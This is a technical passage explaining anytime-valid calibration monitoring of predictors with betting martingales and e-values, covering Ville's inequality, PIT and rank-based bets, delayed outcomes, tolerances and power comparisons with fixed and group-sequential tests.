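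### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the predictor is calibrated, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches a level *b* is at most 1/*b*. The following proof uses the same stopping argument as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches *b*. Making no bet multiplies her wealth by 1, which is also fair, so her expected wealth after *n* outcomes is still 1. If she has reached *b* by then, she has at least *b*. If she has not, she has at least zero. Therefore

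1 ≥ *b* × (the probability that she reaches *b* within *n* outcomes).

Dividing by *b* gives the result for *n* outcomes. Since it holds for every *n*, it also holds for an unlimited future.

The test therefore rejects calibration when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5 percent and 100 for 1 percent. This probability applies to all of the operator's checks combined, however many there are.

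The real false-alarm probability is usually below the limit. De la Peña and colleagues turn the inequality into an equation by keeping the terms the proof drops, including the amount by which the wealth jumps past the threshold. In the example, no outcome multiplies the wealth by more than 1.5, so when it first reaches 20 it is still below 30. If 0.8 is right and the gambler bets on 0.7 forever, she also loses almost everything in the runs that never reach 20, so the false-alarm probability is between 1/30 and 1/20, or 3.3 and 5 percent. De la Peña and colleagues also show that an operator who commits to a last outcome in advance can use a threshold below 20 and gain some power, but then loses the guarantee for any monitoring after that outcome.

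### Why the operator may stop for any reason

An operator might stop the test because the wealth looks high, because the budget has run out or because a similar model has just failed elsewhere. None of these reasons can raise the false-alarm probability above 5 percent. If the predictor is calibrated, then with probability at least 95 percent the wealth never reaches the alarm threshold of 20, so stopping at any time would not produce a false alarm.

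When every bet is fair, expected wealth never exceeds starting wealth, no matter when the bettor stops. This is because stopping is itself a betting strategy (bet nothing from now on), and no strategy makes a profit on average. An e-process is any non-negative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops. Every test martingale is an e-process, but Casgrain and colleagues point out that some e-processes are not test martingales. Ramdas and Wang write that only methods based on e-processes are admissible for anytime-valid testing, which means that for any other valid method, there is one based on an e-process that performs at least as well.

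The decision to stop may use anything known at the time, but not anything learned later. The highest wealth in a year, picked out afterward, is therefore not an e-value, because nobody could have known on that day that it was the peak. Its reciprocal is still a valid p-value. If the wealth peaked at 40 and has since fallen to 3, the operator can report a p-value of 1/40, or 0.025, and still reject at the 5 percent level. To combine this stream with later evidence, however, the operator must multiply by the current wealth of 3, not the peak of 40.

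### No assumption of independence

The proof assumes only one thing about the outcomes, that each event has its stated probability given everything that happened before. The outcomes need not be independent or come from a population that stays the same. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its test for quantile forecasts, which works without a parametric model, independence or stationarity (statistical behaviour that stays constant over time).

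The null hypothesis does not require outcomes to be independent or their frequency to stay constant, which is a large advantage over the classical tests on a validation set. Loan defaults, for example, cluster in recessions. A predictor that raises its default probabilities from 2 to 6 percent when a recession begins can satisfy the null hypothesis exactly, even though defaults are far from independent over the years and their frequency keeps changing.

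However, the predictor has to account for the dependence between outcomes. If wet days tend to follow wet days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every day may be right on average, but a gambler who looks at yesterday's weather will make money betting against the forecasts. Rejecting the forecaster is correct, because 30 percent was the wrong probability every day given the previous day's weather. But someone who only cares about the long-run average might mistake the rejection for a false alarm.

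The null hypothesis therefore depends on what the gambler is allowed to see. Antonov and colleagues define calibration relative to the auditor's information and show that more information makes the requirement stricter. A wholesaler who sees only a retailer's past forecast errors tests a weaker requirement than one who also sees the promotions calendar. With less information the test is still valid, but it may have no power against errors that the missing information would reveal.

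### How fast the wealth grows

Because wealth multiplies, it is easier to follow its logarithm, which adds. If the true probability is *r*, the average change in log wealth per outcome is

*r* · ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.8 and both *q* and *r* equal to 0.7, this is 0.7 × ln 0.875 + 0.3 × ln 1.5, or about 0.028. Reaching 20 requires a log wealth of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 106 outcomes at this rate. The true average is slightly higher, between 106 and 121, because the wealth usually overshoots 20. The number of outcomes needed varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 90.

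The gambler should judge a bet by its average log multiplier, or growth rate, because maximising expected wealth can ruin her. With *L* = −5, she puts everything on the event not happening, so her wealth is multiplied by 5 if she is right and by 0 if she is wrong. If the event's true probability is 0.7, her expected multiplier is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, but she loses everything the first time the event happens and can never bet again. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to make this point in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*.

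The growth rate is highest when *q* equals the true probability. The table shows the growth rate for other values of *q* when the predicted probability is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7.

| Bet on *q* | Growth of log wealth per outcome | Outcomes needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.011 | 276 |
| 0.75 | 0.022 | 138 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 106 |
| 0.60 | 0.007 | 456 |
| 0.50 | −0.054 | wealth shrinks |

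Betting on half the true error requires about 30 percent more outcomes than betting on the true error. Betting on double the true error requires more than four times as many, and betting on triple loses money even though the direction is right. An operator who is unsure of the size of the error should therefore bet cautiously.

### Why low wealth does not prove calibration

If the predictor is calibrated, the gambler who bets on 0.7 against its 0.8 loses about 0.026 in log wealth per outcome on average, and after 100 outcomes her wealth has typically fallen from 1 to about 0.08. If the true probability is instead 0.9, she loses about 0.080 in log wealth per outcome, and her wealth after 100 outcomes is typically about 0.0003. She loses faster in this case because the predictor's 0.8 is too low, and she bet that it was too high.

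Low wealth is evidence against the particular alternative that the gambler bet on, which here is a probability of 0.7. If the true probability were always 0.7, the chance of the wealth ever falling to 1/20 would be at most 5 percent. This follows from applying Ville's inequality to the reciprocal of the wealth, which is a test martingale when 0.7 is right. Low wealth does not rule out other alternatives, such as 0.79 or 0.9.

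Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test lets the analyst accept the null hypothesis. It uses the same likelihood ratio but has a lower boundary as well as an upper one, and the analyst sets both to meet specified error probabilities. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) contrasts this with tests based on wealth, which can only reject. Wald's lower boundary makes sense when there are only two candidates, such as 0.8 and 0.7, but a deployed predictor can be miscalibrated in many ways. Arnold and colleagues argue that a rule for stopping and accepting is not much use to forecasters, who usually want to keep monitoring.

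Falling wealth can even be a sign that the predictor has developed a new fault. If the operator has learned from past outcomes that the forecasts are too high and they then become too low, the operator keeps betting that they are too high, and tends to lose wealth, until the estimates adjust. Arnold and colleagues note that such a fall typically means that the kind of miscalibration has changed.

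A long calibrated period also delays the detection of later miscalibration. After 500 calibrated outcomes, the gambler who always bets on 0.7 typically has less than three millionths of her original dollar. If the true probability then drops to 0.7, she needs about 560 outcomes to reach $20 instead of 106. Monitors designed to detect changes therefore restart the wealth in some way.

### Learning the bets from past outcomes

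In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the predictor is wrong or in which direction. The operator can learn from the outcomes as they arrive, as long as each bet uses only information available before its outcome.

Suppose the gambler could choose *q* after seeing the outcome. Against a forecast of 0.8, she would set *q* = 1 when the event happened, multiplying her wealth by 1.25, and *q* = 0 when it did not, multiplying it by 5. Even if 0.8 were right, the expected multiplier would be 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, so she would double her money on average at every step against a perfect forecaster. Fitting a recalibration curve to data that include the current case is a milder version of this mistake.

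One valid way to choose each bet is to fit a model to all the earlier cases. For yes/no forecasts, the operator could re-estimate the calibration intercept and slope after each outcome, then use the fitted curve to convert the next forecast *p* into *q*. A bad estimate makes the wealth grow more slowly or shrink, but it cannot cause extra false alarms.

Another method is to split the starting wealth among several gamblers and add up their winnings and remaining stakes. Suppose one gets 50 cents to bet on 0.7 against 0.8, and another gets 50 cents to bet on 0.9 against 0.8. Their total is also a fair bet, because each bets at fair odds. If the truth is 0.7, the first gambler alone has half of what she would have had with the full dollar. The operator therefore loses at most ln 2, or 0.69, in log wealth, which delays the alarm by about 25 outcomes. With both gamblers, the test can detect errors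 in both directions.

More gamblers can cover a whole range of bets. Kurečka and colleagues spread the wealth over a continuous family of bets and prove that the log wealth lost relative to the best single bet in the family grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. If the best bet makes money at a steady rate, this loss eventually becomes negligible, but it can still matter in a short run. In one of their simulations, an agent moves along a line of 13 cells in a wind that its model leaves out. Their monitor raised the alarm after about 175 steps with the best fixed setting, and after about 350 when it had to learn the setting.

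Casgrain and colleagues let the operator redistribute the wealth among the bets at every step based on past data, which they call predictable mixing. They choose the bets with algorithms from online convex optimisation, which studies how to make repeated decisions almost as well as the best fixed decision in hindsight. They use the guarantees of these algorithms to prove that the test eventually rejects with probability 1 under a wide range of persistent errors.

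### Bets on whole distributions

When the forecast is a whole distribution, the operator can bet on its PIT value. If the forecasts are calibrated, each PIT value is uniform between 0 and 1. Any probability density on that interval has an average height of 1, so its height at the observed PIT value is an e-value. The operator bets by choosing the density she thinks the PIT values follow.

Arnold and colleagues use the family of beta densities. The multiplier for a PIT value *z* is

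*E*(*z*) = *z*^(*a* − 1) · (1 − *z*)^(*b* − 1) / B(*a*, *b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers and B(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the total area 1. With *a* = *b* = 1, the density is flat and there is no bet. If both numbers are below 1 it has a U shape, which is a bet that the forecasts are too narrow, and if both are above 1 it has a hump, which is a bet that they are too wide. If *a* is larger than *b*, the density leans to the right, which is a bet that the outcomes tend to be higher than forecast.

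For example, with *a* = *b* = 0.5, an outcome in the tail of the forecast, with a PIT of 0.05, multiplies the wealth by 1.46, while an outcome at the forecast median multiplies it by 0.64. If the forecasts are too narrow, enough outcomes will fall in the tails for the wealth to grow overall.

After each outcome, Arnold and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the PIT values so far most probable. In 1947, Wald had already suggested betting on running estimates of this kind. Arnold and colleagues also considered the bet with the highest guaranteed growth rate over the whole beta family, but that means staking nothing, because the family includes densities arbitrarily close to uniform.

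Estimates from two or three outcomes are very unstable, so Arnold and colleagues set the first ten multipliers to 1. Rounding can produce PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, where a beta density may be zero or infinite. A single multiplier of zero would leave the wealth at zero permanently, so they skip these outcomes, which is the same as not betting on them. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, also skip them but record how often they occur. If they occur often, no test is needed to reject uniformity, because a uniform variable would practically never take those values.

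Beta densities cannot describe every pattern. For example, a forecaster with several faults may produce a PIT histogram with two humps in unusual places. Arnold and colleagues therefore also offer bets based on kernel density estimates, which smooth the earlier PIT values into a curve of any shape. These estimates need more data to become accurate, and they can be zero where no earlier value has fallen, so a new value there would wipe out the operator's wealth. To prevent this, the operator can keep a share of the wealth out of each bet. Arnold and colleagues set this share to 1/*t* at the *t*-th outcome.

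The fitted density also helps with diagnosis, because rising wealth shows only that something is wrong. Grob and colleagues plot the densities they bet on over time, so readers can see whether the forecasts were too narrow or biased when the evidence accumulated.

### Bets on ranks

Weather centres often issue an ensemble, a set of perhaps 20 or 50 simulated outcomes, instead of a formula for the distribution. The operator can then record the rank of the real outcome among the simulated ones. With 20 simulations there are 21 possible ranks, each with probability 1/21 if the ensemble is calibrated. If the gambler assigned probability *w* to the observed rank, her wealth is multiplied by *w* divided by 1/21, or 21*w*.

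The simplest way to choose the probabilities is to use the frequencies of the earlier ranks. Arnold and colleagues add one imaginary observation to each rank so that no probability is zero. Suppose the real value has exceeded all 20 simulations in nine of 79 outcomes, against an expected 3.8. The gambler gives the top rank a probability of (9 + 1)/(79 + 21) = 0.1, so another outcome in that rank multiplies her wealth by 2.1. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain this with the rank histogram. The evidence against calibration grows when an outcome makes the histogram less flat by falling in a rank that has already been too common, and shrinks when an outcome makes it flatter by falling in one that has been too rare.

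This method is slow because it has to estimate 21 separate frequencies. Arnold and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial distribution, a version of the beta distribution for whole numbers, unless there are few ranks or a lot of data. It has only two parameters and can produce the same slopes, humps and U shapes.

Allen and colleagues extend the rank test to forecasts of many quantities at once, such as a map of wind speeds. They reduce each simulated map and the observed map to a single number, for instance the average wind speed or its variance across the map, and then rank the observed number among the simulated ones. Each summary can reveal a different fault. The simplest correction for running several tests is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests, so an operator who runs three at an overall level of 5 percent needs one test to reach a wealth of 60.

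### Bets on quantile forecasts

Some forecasters issue only a quantile. A shop may want to know the level of demand that it will exceed on only one day in ten, so that it can order that much stock. This is the 90 percent quantile, and if the forecast is right, demand falls at or below it with probability 0.9. (This assumes that demand has no appreciable chance of equalling the forecast exactly.)

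The operator can treat "demand was at or below the forecast" as a yes/no event with a stated probability of 0.9. The multiplier is 1 + *L*(*H* − 0.9), where *H* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the stake *L* can be anywhere from −10 to 1.11. If the operator suspects that the real frequency is 0.8, the corresponding stake is −1.11. This multiplies the wealth by 0.89 on each day that demand is at or below the forecast and by 2 on each day that it is above.

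This is a special case of a construction by Casgrain and colleagues, which works for any forecast quantity that has an "identification function", a function of forecast and outcome that averages zero when the forecast is right. For a quantile, the function is *H* minus the stated probability, which stays between −1 and 1 however extreme the outcome is. The test therefore works for insurance claims or stock market losses without any assumption about how large they can get. For a mean, the function is the outcome minus the forecast. If this difference has no limit, a single outcome could make the wealth negative, so the test needs an assumption about how rare extreme values are.

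When outcomes are whole numbers, they may have an appreciable chance of exactly equaling the forecast. Even a correct 90 percent quantile can then have, for example, a 93 percent chance of covering the outcome. Antonov and colleagues handle this by averaging the wealth from two one-sided bets. The first is a bet that outcomes fall below the forecast too often, and the second is a bet that they fall at or below it too rarely.

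If the forecaster issues several quantiles, the PIT value is known only to lie within a range. For example, an outcome between the 20 and 30 percent quantiles has a PIT between 0.2 and 0.3. Arnold and colleagues bet separately that the lower ends of these ranges are too high and that the upper ends are too low, and average the two multipliers. The first bet uses an increasing density. If the forecasts are calibrated, the lower ends should tend to be smaller than a uniform variable, so its multiplier is at most 1 on average. The second bet uses a decreasing density for the same reason.

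### Outcomes that arrive later

So far, we have assumed that each outcome is known before the next forecast, but often it is not. A central bank may publish a forecast every month for inflation 12 months ahead, so about a dozen forecasts are always waiting for their outcomes. The simple product of multipliers is a valid test only when *h*, the number of steps between forecast and outcome, is 1.

The test's guarantee can fail when forecasts cover overlapping periods, because the same surprise affects several outcomes. An oil shock, for example, will affect inflation over many of the 12-month periods at once. In an extreme case, a predictor correctly gives each of two events a probability of 0.8, but either both happen or neither does. The gambler has to bet on both before either is known. If she bets as if each probability were 0.7, she multiplies her wealth by 0.875² = 0.766 with probability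 0.8 and by 1.5² = 2.25 with probability 0.2. Her wealth is therefore multiplied by 1.0625 on average, although both forecasts are right. After 50 such pairs, her expected wealth is about 21 times her starting wealth, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The remedy is to divide the outcomes into *h* interleaved series. With monthly forecasts for 12 months ahead, one series contains only the outcomes for January, another those for February, and so on. By the time the bank forecasts next January's inflation, it knows this January's, so the operator knows each outcome in a series before placing the next bet in that series. Each series has its own wealth, which is a test martingale, and its own estimates for choosing the bets. The operator then averages the wealth of the *h* series.

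This average is an e-value at any time fixed in advance, but Arnold and colleagues explain that it is not generally an e-process, because outcomes in the other series can give early information about bets that are still open. For example, if energy prices have just jumped, the operator may expect several open bets to lose and could stop before they are counted. They prove that the average has an expected value of at most 1 if, after deciding to stop, the operator waits another *h* − 1 steps and includes the bets that were open.

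To raise an alarm immediately, the operator can use a higher threshold. Arnold and colleagues average the highest wealth each series has reached so far and reject when this average reaches *e* · ln(*h*)/α, where *e* ≈ 2.718. At the 5 percent level, the threshold is about 60 for *h* = 3, 97 for *h* = 6 and 135 for *h* = 12. Ville's inequality implies that one divided by the peak wealth is a valid p-value for each series. An earlier theorem on combining p-values implies that the harmonic mean of *h* p-values, multiplied by *e* · ln(*h*), is also a valid p-value, however the series depend on each other.

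The operator can instead assume that every open bet will lose as much as it can. When the operator stops, each of the other series has one open bet. If every bet is on 0.7 against 0.8, the worst outcome multiplies a series' value by 0.875. An average of 20/0.875, or 22.9, is therefore enough to reject, whatever the value of *h*. This penalty is much smaller than the logarithmic one, but the method only works for cautious bets. Grob and colleagues warn that the correction becomes very conservative if a bet can lose nearly everything, as most beta bets can.

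Most of the delay comes from each series receiving only one outcome in every *h*, and less of it from the higher threshold. A monthly forecast for a year ahead adds one outcome per year to each series. In the example with 0.8 and 0.7, a series needs more than a hundred outcomes to reach even 20, so the operator would wait over a century. At long horizons, the test can find only large errors in a reasonable time.

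### Allowing for small errors

A streaming test with well-chosen bets will eventually reject any predictor with a persistent error, however small. As with a validation set, the operator may prefer to test only whether the true probability is within a tolerance *d* of the stated one.

To tolerate small errors, the operator bets only against errors larger than *d*. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.05, any true probability from 0.75 to 0.85 is acceptable. A gambler who suspects that the truth is 0.7 now has to bet against 0.75, the nearest acceptable value. Her wealth is multiplied by 0.70/0.75 = 0.933 if the event happens and by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.75, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If it is between 0.75 and 0.85, the event is more likely and the expected multiplier is below 1. Ville's inequality therefore applies as before, and the threshold is still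 20.

The operator can cover errors in both directions by giving half the starting wealth to a second gambler, who bets on 0.9 against 0.85. The guarantee still holds if the true probability varies from case to case within the acceptable range.

Kurečka and colleagues study this problem for outcomes with any finite number of possible values. In their general method, the operator chooses a suspected distribution, finds the acceptable distribution closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and bets on the first against the second. This divergence is the growth rate a gambler would achieve with that bet if the suspected distribution were true. If the suspected distribution is itself acceptable, the multiplier is 1, so the operator makes no bet.

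They also prove that using only betting monitors loses nothing in this setting. For any monitor whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, there is a betting monitor that has the same guarantee and never raises its alarm later than the original.

The tolerance makes the test slower when the error is only slightly too large. In the example, if the true probability is 0.7, the log wealth grows by 0.0064 per outcome instead of 0.028, so reaching 20 takes about 468 outcomes instead of 106. The gambler can profit only from the five percentage points by which the error exceeds the tolerance, and for small errors the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of that excess. The test still detects larger errors quickly. Kurečka and colleagues give an example in which the acceptable range is 0.65 to 0.85 and the true probability is 0.95. A simple bet that multiplies the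 wealth by 1.1 or 0.4 then reaches 20 after about 67 outcomes.

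## Calculation and simulation: how much data each kind of check needs

A streaming test with sensible bets eventually catches any persistent error, but an operator needs to know how soon. The best fixed test has more power at any one sample size, because an anytime-valid test spreads its false-alarm probability over all sample sizes. The gap depends heavily on how closely the bets match the predictor's actual error.

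### What the freedom to stop costs

*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives a simple benchmark. A variable has a standard deviation of 1 and should have a mean of 0, but its true mean is 0.3. With 100 observations, the ordinary one-sided z-test, which compares the sample average with what chance would produce, rejects a mean of 0 with probability 91 percent. A gambler who knows the true mean and bets on it reaches a wealth of 20 within 100 observations with probability 79 percent. If she has to estimate the mean from earlier observations, the probability falls to 47 percent.

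Being able to stop at any time accounts for 12 percentage points of the difference here, and not knowing the size of the error accounts for another 32. Not knowing the size doesn't weaken the z-test, because the same test is the most powerful one against every positive mean.

Part of the 12-point loss comes from unused false-alarm probability. By a normal approximation, the gambler who bets on 0.3 has about a 3.4 percent chance of a false alarm in the first 100 observations, because the guarantee also covers all later observations. She also uses some of that probability on early lucky streaks that would have faded by the hundredth observation, and the z-test ignores those streaks.

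Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, compare the power of three tests when the true mean is 0.13. The fixed test has a power of 0.90 with 500 observations. Their own sequential method, explained below, has 0.91 with 510 observations, and a test based on an e-process has 0.44. They write that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test.

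However, the e-process in that comparison spreads its bets over possible means according to a standard normal distribution, so a typical bet is on a mean several times larger than 0.13 in magnitude, and half the money is on negative means. A gambler who bet on exactly 0.13 would have a power of about 0.79 by the same normal approximation. Most of the gap between 0.90 and 0.44 therefore comes from poorly placed bets. An operator who knows roughly which errors would matter can avoid much of this loss by concentrating the bets on those errors.

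### What early stopping gives back

The main benefit of a sequential test is that it often finishes early, which its power at a fixed sample size doesn't measure. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, simulated an experiment in which every second subject receives a treatment that shifts the outcome by 0.16 standard deviations. At a significance level of 1 percent, a fixed test needs 2,676 subjects to reach a power of 0.95. If the experimenter looks at the anytime-valid test only once, after 2,676 subjects, its power is 0.73.

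The anytime-valid test's advantage comes from checking it repeatedly. When Lindon and colleagues checked it after every subject, it rejected after 1,806 subjects on average, with a median of 1,616. Some runs needed more than the fixed test's 2,676 subjects, but the anytime-valid test could continue until it rejected, whereas the fixed test would have missed the effect in 5 percent of experiments. When they doubled the true effect without changing the design, the anytime-valid test's average fell to 515 subjects, while the fixed test would still have used all 2,676.

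Planners usually size a study for the smallest effect they care about, so the true effect is often larger than the planned one. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports that, in surveys where people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes, early stopping saves more than 20 percent of the planned sample on average when the true effect is only 25 percent above the target. Since the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a planner who had known the true effect could have cut the sample by 36 percent. Early stopping achieves more than half of that reduction without requiring the planner to know the true effect in advance.

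Whether this is worth the lost power depends on how much the operator values an early answer. Van Meer and Koning (2025) tried to quantify this tradeoff in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*. They simulated one treated unit and 20 untreated ones, with an effect of 1.5 standard deviations. A test earned credit for every period in which it had already rejected the null hypothesis, and the credit shrank by a constant factor each period.

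The sequential test that knew the effect size scored better than a fixed test at any date when the discount factor was 0.8 or more. At lower factors, a fixed test after very few periods scored better. The sequential test that had to learn the effect size did worse than fixed tests at a substantial range of dates, whatever the discount factor. But nobody knows the best date for a fixed test in advance, and repeating the test every period raised its false-alarm probability to as much as 20 percent.

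### Simulations with forecasts

Arnold and colleagues ran the comparison on calibration itself. They drew 360 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and tested normal forecasts whose mean was off by up to 0.5 and whose spread parameter was off by up to 50 percent. They repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of errors, testing at the 5 percent significance level.

For PIT values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias better, but sequential bets based on beta densities were better at detecting forecasts that were too narrow or too wide. The bets could beat a fixed test because they target slopes, humps and U shapes, which were the errors in the simulation, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any departure from uniformity and is rather insensitive in the tails. A fixed test designed for the same shapes would presumably do better still.

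Bets based on beta densities generally had more power than bets based on kernel density estimates, though the difference shrank in larger samples. For the outcome's rank in an ensemble of 20, beta-binomial bets detected errors more often than the classical chi-squared test, while bets based on a separate frequency for each of the 21 ranks had little power.

The e-values were competitive only because Arnold and colleagues counted a rejection if the wealth reached 20 at any time up to the 360th outcome. When they used only the final wealth, the rejection rates fell below those of the classical tests. Wealth can pass 20 and then shrink again, so an operator who calculates it once a year gives up power in exchange for an option to stop early that they never use.

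### Following a fixed test to its verdict

Koning and van Meer's construction loses no power at the planned sample size. The operator starts with an ordinary test planned for *N* observations. After each observation, she calculates the probability that this test will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that it is true.

For the z-test, this probability is

*Q*ₙ = Φ( (*S*ₙ/√*N* − 1.645) / √(1 − *n*/*N*) ),

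where *S*ₙ is the sum of the first *n* observations in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Before any data, *Q* is 0.05. Suppose *N* is 100 and the observations average exactly 0.3 throughout. After 50 of them, *S* is 15 and *Q* is 0.42. After 75 it is 0.89, and after 90 it is 0.9996. At the hundredth observation the result is known, so *Q* becomes 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. This is why the sequential test matches the z-test at *N*: by then they are the same test.

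*Q* is also a martingale under the null hypothesis. If the operator expected tomorrow's probability to be higher than today's, today's would be too low. The expected value of *Q* is therefore 0.05 whenever she stops. Dividing *Q* by 0.05 gives a test martingale like those in the previous section, which starts at 1 and ends at either 20 or 0. A fixed 5 percent test is thus equivalent to a bet that either multiplies the stake by 20 or loses all of it.

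Koning and van Meer prove that the operator may also stop at any time and use the current *Q* as the significance level of a new test. In the example, *Q* is 0.42 after 50 observations, so she could redesign the study and run the next test at a level of 42 percent, and the false-alarm probability of the whole procedure would still be at most 5 percent. If *Q* had fallen to 0.01, the next test would have to use a level of 1 percent.

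### Whether validity is free

The construction shows that anytime validity need not reduce power at *N*, but an operator who wants an early alarm still has to give up some of that power. Before the last observation, the z-test's *Q* stays below 1 because an extreme final value could still change the result. In the example, the gambler betting on 0.3 reaches 20 at the 67th observation, while the induced test cannot formally reject before the hundredth.

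Holmes and Walker allow early rejection by running the final test at a slightly stricter level. With a level of 4.75 percent, the operator can reject as soon as *Q* reaches 0.95, since Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to 0.0475/0.95, or 5 percent. (Their simulations show that for the z-test a threshold of 0.88 is already enough, because the inequality leaves some slack.)

This early stopping requires only a slightly larger maximum sample. To keep the power at 90 percent, a test planned for 500 observations needs a maximum of 509, and with the 0.95 threshold it stops after 400 on average. A lower threshold stops the test earlier but loses more power. With a maximum of 500 and a true mean of 0.13, a test with a threshold of 0.1 stops after 244 observations on average and has 82 percent power. Holmes and Walker also prove that, when the threshold comes from Ville's inequality,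 the test matches the fixed test's power only if it never rejects early.

The more serious difficulty for a deployed predictor is that the test needs a fixed horizon *N*. If the predictor is calibrated, *Q* ends at 0 with probability 95 percent, which leaves the gambler no money to continue betting. An operator who starts a new 5 percent test every year has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Koning and van Meer acknowledge the finite horizon and the loss of everything at *N*, and say they do not advocate such tests for everyone.

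They also explain that the likelihood-ratio gambler's wealth is the limit of their construction as *N* grows very large and the significance level becomes extremely strict. In one of their examples, with a mean of 0.5 and *N* = 100, the significance level that matches the likelihood-ratio bet is 0.0000037. The usual bet preserves the chance of overwhelming evidence in the distant future, which is unnecessary for a 5 percent test at a known date.

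"Free" is therefore a fair description for a study with an end date, but misleading for indefinite monitoring. A vendor on a one-year contract could reasonably use the construction, but a hospital that expects to run a model for as long as it works would do better with bets that can continue.

For forecasts, the construction is easiest to apply to one-step-ahead PIT values. The operator can fill in the missing values with uniform random numbers, whatever the forecasts turn out to be, then run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the completed sample and repeat this thousands of times. The share of rejections estimates *Q*. Holmes and Walker describe this procedure for any fully specified distribution.

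Yes/no forecasts are harder because the null distribution of the final statistic depends on probabilities that the predictor has not yet issued, and inventing them would violate the prequential principle. This problem does not arise if every forecast in a group is 20 percent. Holmes and Walker's version for yes/no outcomes addresses a different problem, comparing two groups that share one unknown rate.

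The operator can plan to end the test when the accumulated variance Σ*p*(1 − *p*) reaches a set total, instead of after a set number of cases. Each forecast of 20 percent adds 0.16 to this sum, and each forecast of 2 percent adds about 0.02. If the planned total is 94, the test ends after 588 forecasts of 20 percent or about 4,800 forecasts of 2 percent. Future forecasts then affect how long the test takes but hardly affect its null distribution, which is approximately normal.

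### Planned looks

Group-sequential designs, such as Pocock's for clinical trials, offer a compromise. Pocock used the same threshold at every look, but a planner can also divide the false-alarm probability unequally among the looks. *Independent increments and group sequential tests* (2025) simulates trials of up to 1,000 patients with a typical schedule, in which the cumulative false-alarm probability is allowed to reach 0.25 percent at the first of five looks, then 0.5, 2, 3.5 and finally 5 percent. The early thresholds are very strict, which leaves most of the false-alarm probability for the later looks, when there is more data.

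The thresholds depend on how strongly the results at different looks are correlated. In those simulations, every test kept its false-alarm probability close to 5 percent except an unadjusted rank test, whose correlations did not match the ones used to calculate the thresholds. The statistic *Z* for yes/no forecasts fits the standard calculation because its correlation between looks at similar cases is √(*m*/*n*).

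Detecting a small effect reliably takes a lot of data, even with more interim analyses or better rules for adjusting the sample size. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) compares group-sequential designs with maximum sample sizes of 306, 366 and 570, along with designs that adjust the sample size after an interim result. Among the designs with nearly identical power, none had the smallest expected sample size for every treatment effect. Only the design with a maximum of 570 had adequate power against the smallest effect of interest, and its expected sample size was considerably larger.

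When a predictor's labels arrive in quarterly batches, four planned looks a year may lose very little compared with continuous monitoring, since there are no new labels between batches. The planned looks are still limited by needing an end date.

### A worked case: 20 percent becomes 25

Suppose a hospital's model gives every patient in some group a 20 percent risk of readmission, and the true rate rises to 25 percent just as the test begins. We treat the patients' outcomes as independent. A gambler who knows the new rate bets on 25 percent, which multiplies her wealth by 1.25 for each readmission and by 0.9375 for each patient who stays out of hospital. Her log wealth grows on average by

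0.25 × ln 1.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.9375 = 0.0074

per outcome, so reaching 20 takes about 406 outcomes on average.

For a one-sided fixed test at the 5 percent level, the required sample is

*n* = [ (1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + *z* × √(0.25 × 0.75)) / 0.05 ]²,

with *z* = 0.84 for a power of 80 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent. This gives 418 and 588 outcomes.

The figures 406 and 418 measure different things, so they don't show that the two tests are equally fast. The first is an average over runs that vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 340, and the second is the sample size at which the fixed test succeeds four times out of five. The table also gives a normal approximation of how long the gambler must wait for the same chances of success.

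| Outcomes needed | True rate 25% | True rate 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Best bet, average until wealth reaches 20 | 406 | 2,450 |
| Best bet, 80% power | about 600 | about 3,600 |
| Best bet, 90% power | about 840 | about 5,000 |
| Fixed test, 80% power | 418 | 2,530 |
| Fixed test, 90% power | 588 | 3,530 |

On equal terms, the bet therefore needs about 1.4 times as many outcomes as the fixed test, but the median run raises the alarm after only about 310. If Holmes and Walker's results for the normal mean carry over, their method would need a maximum sample size of about 600 outcomes here for 90 percent power and would stop after about 470 on average.

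The calculation also favors the fixed test by starting its sample exactly when the rate changes, which no operator can count on in practice. If half the sample comes from before the change, the observed rate averages only 22.5 percent. The gambler has a similar problem if she lost money on calibrated forecasts before the change.

Every test needs about six times as many outcomes to detect an error of two percentage points as to detect an error of five, and no choice of test can avoid this. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) studies tests that are certain to reject eventually when the null hypothesis is false. It proves that the number of outcomes they need on average is at least proportional to one divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small errors, this divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error. In some problems the bound also includes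 an extra factor that grows very slowly.

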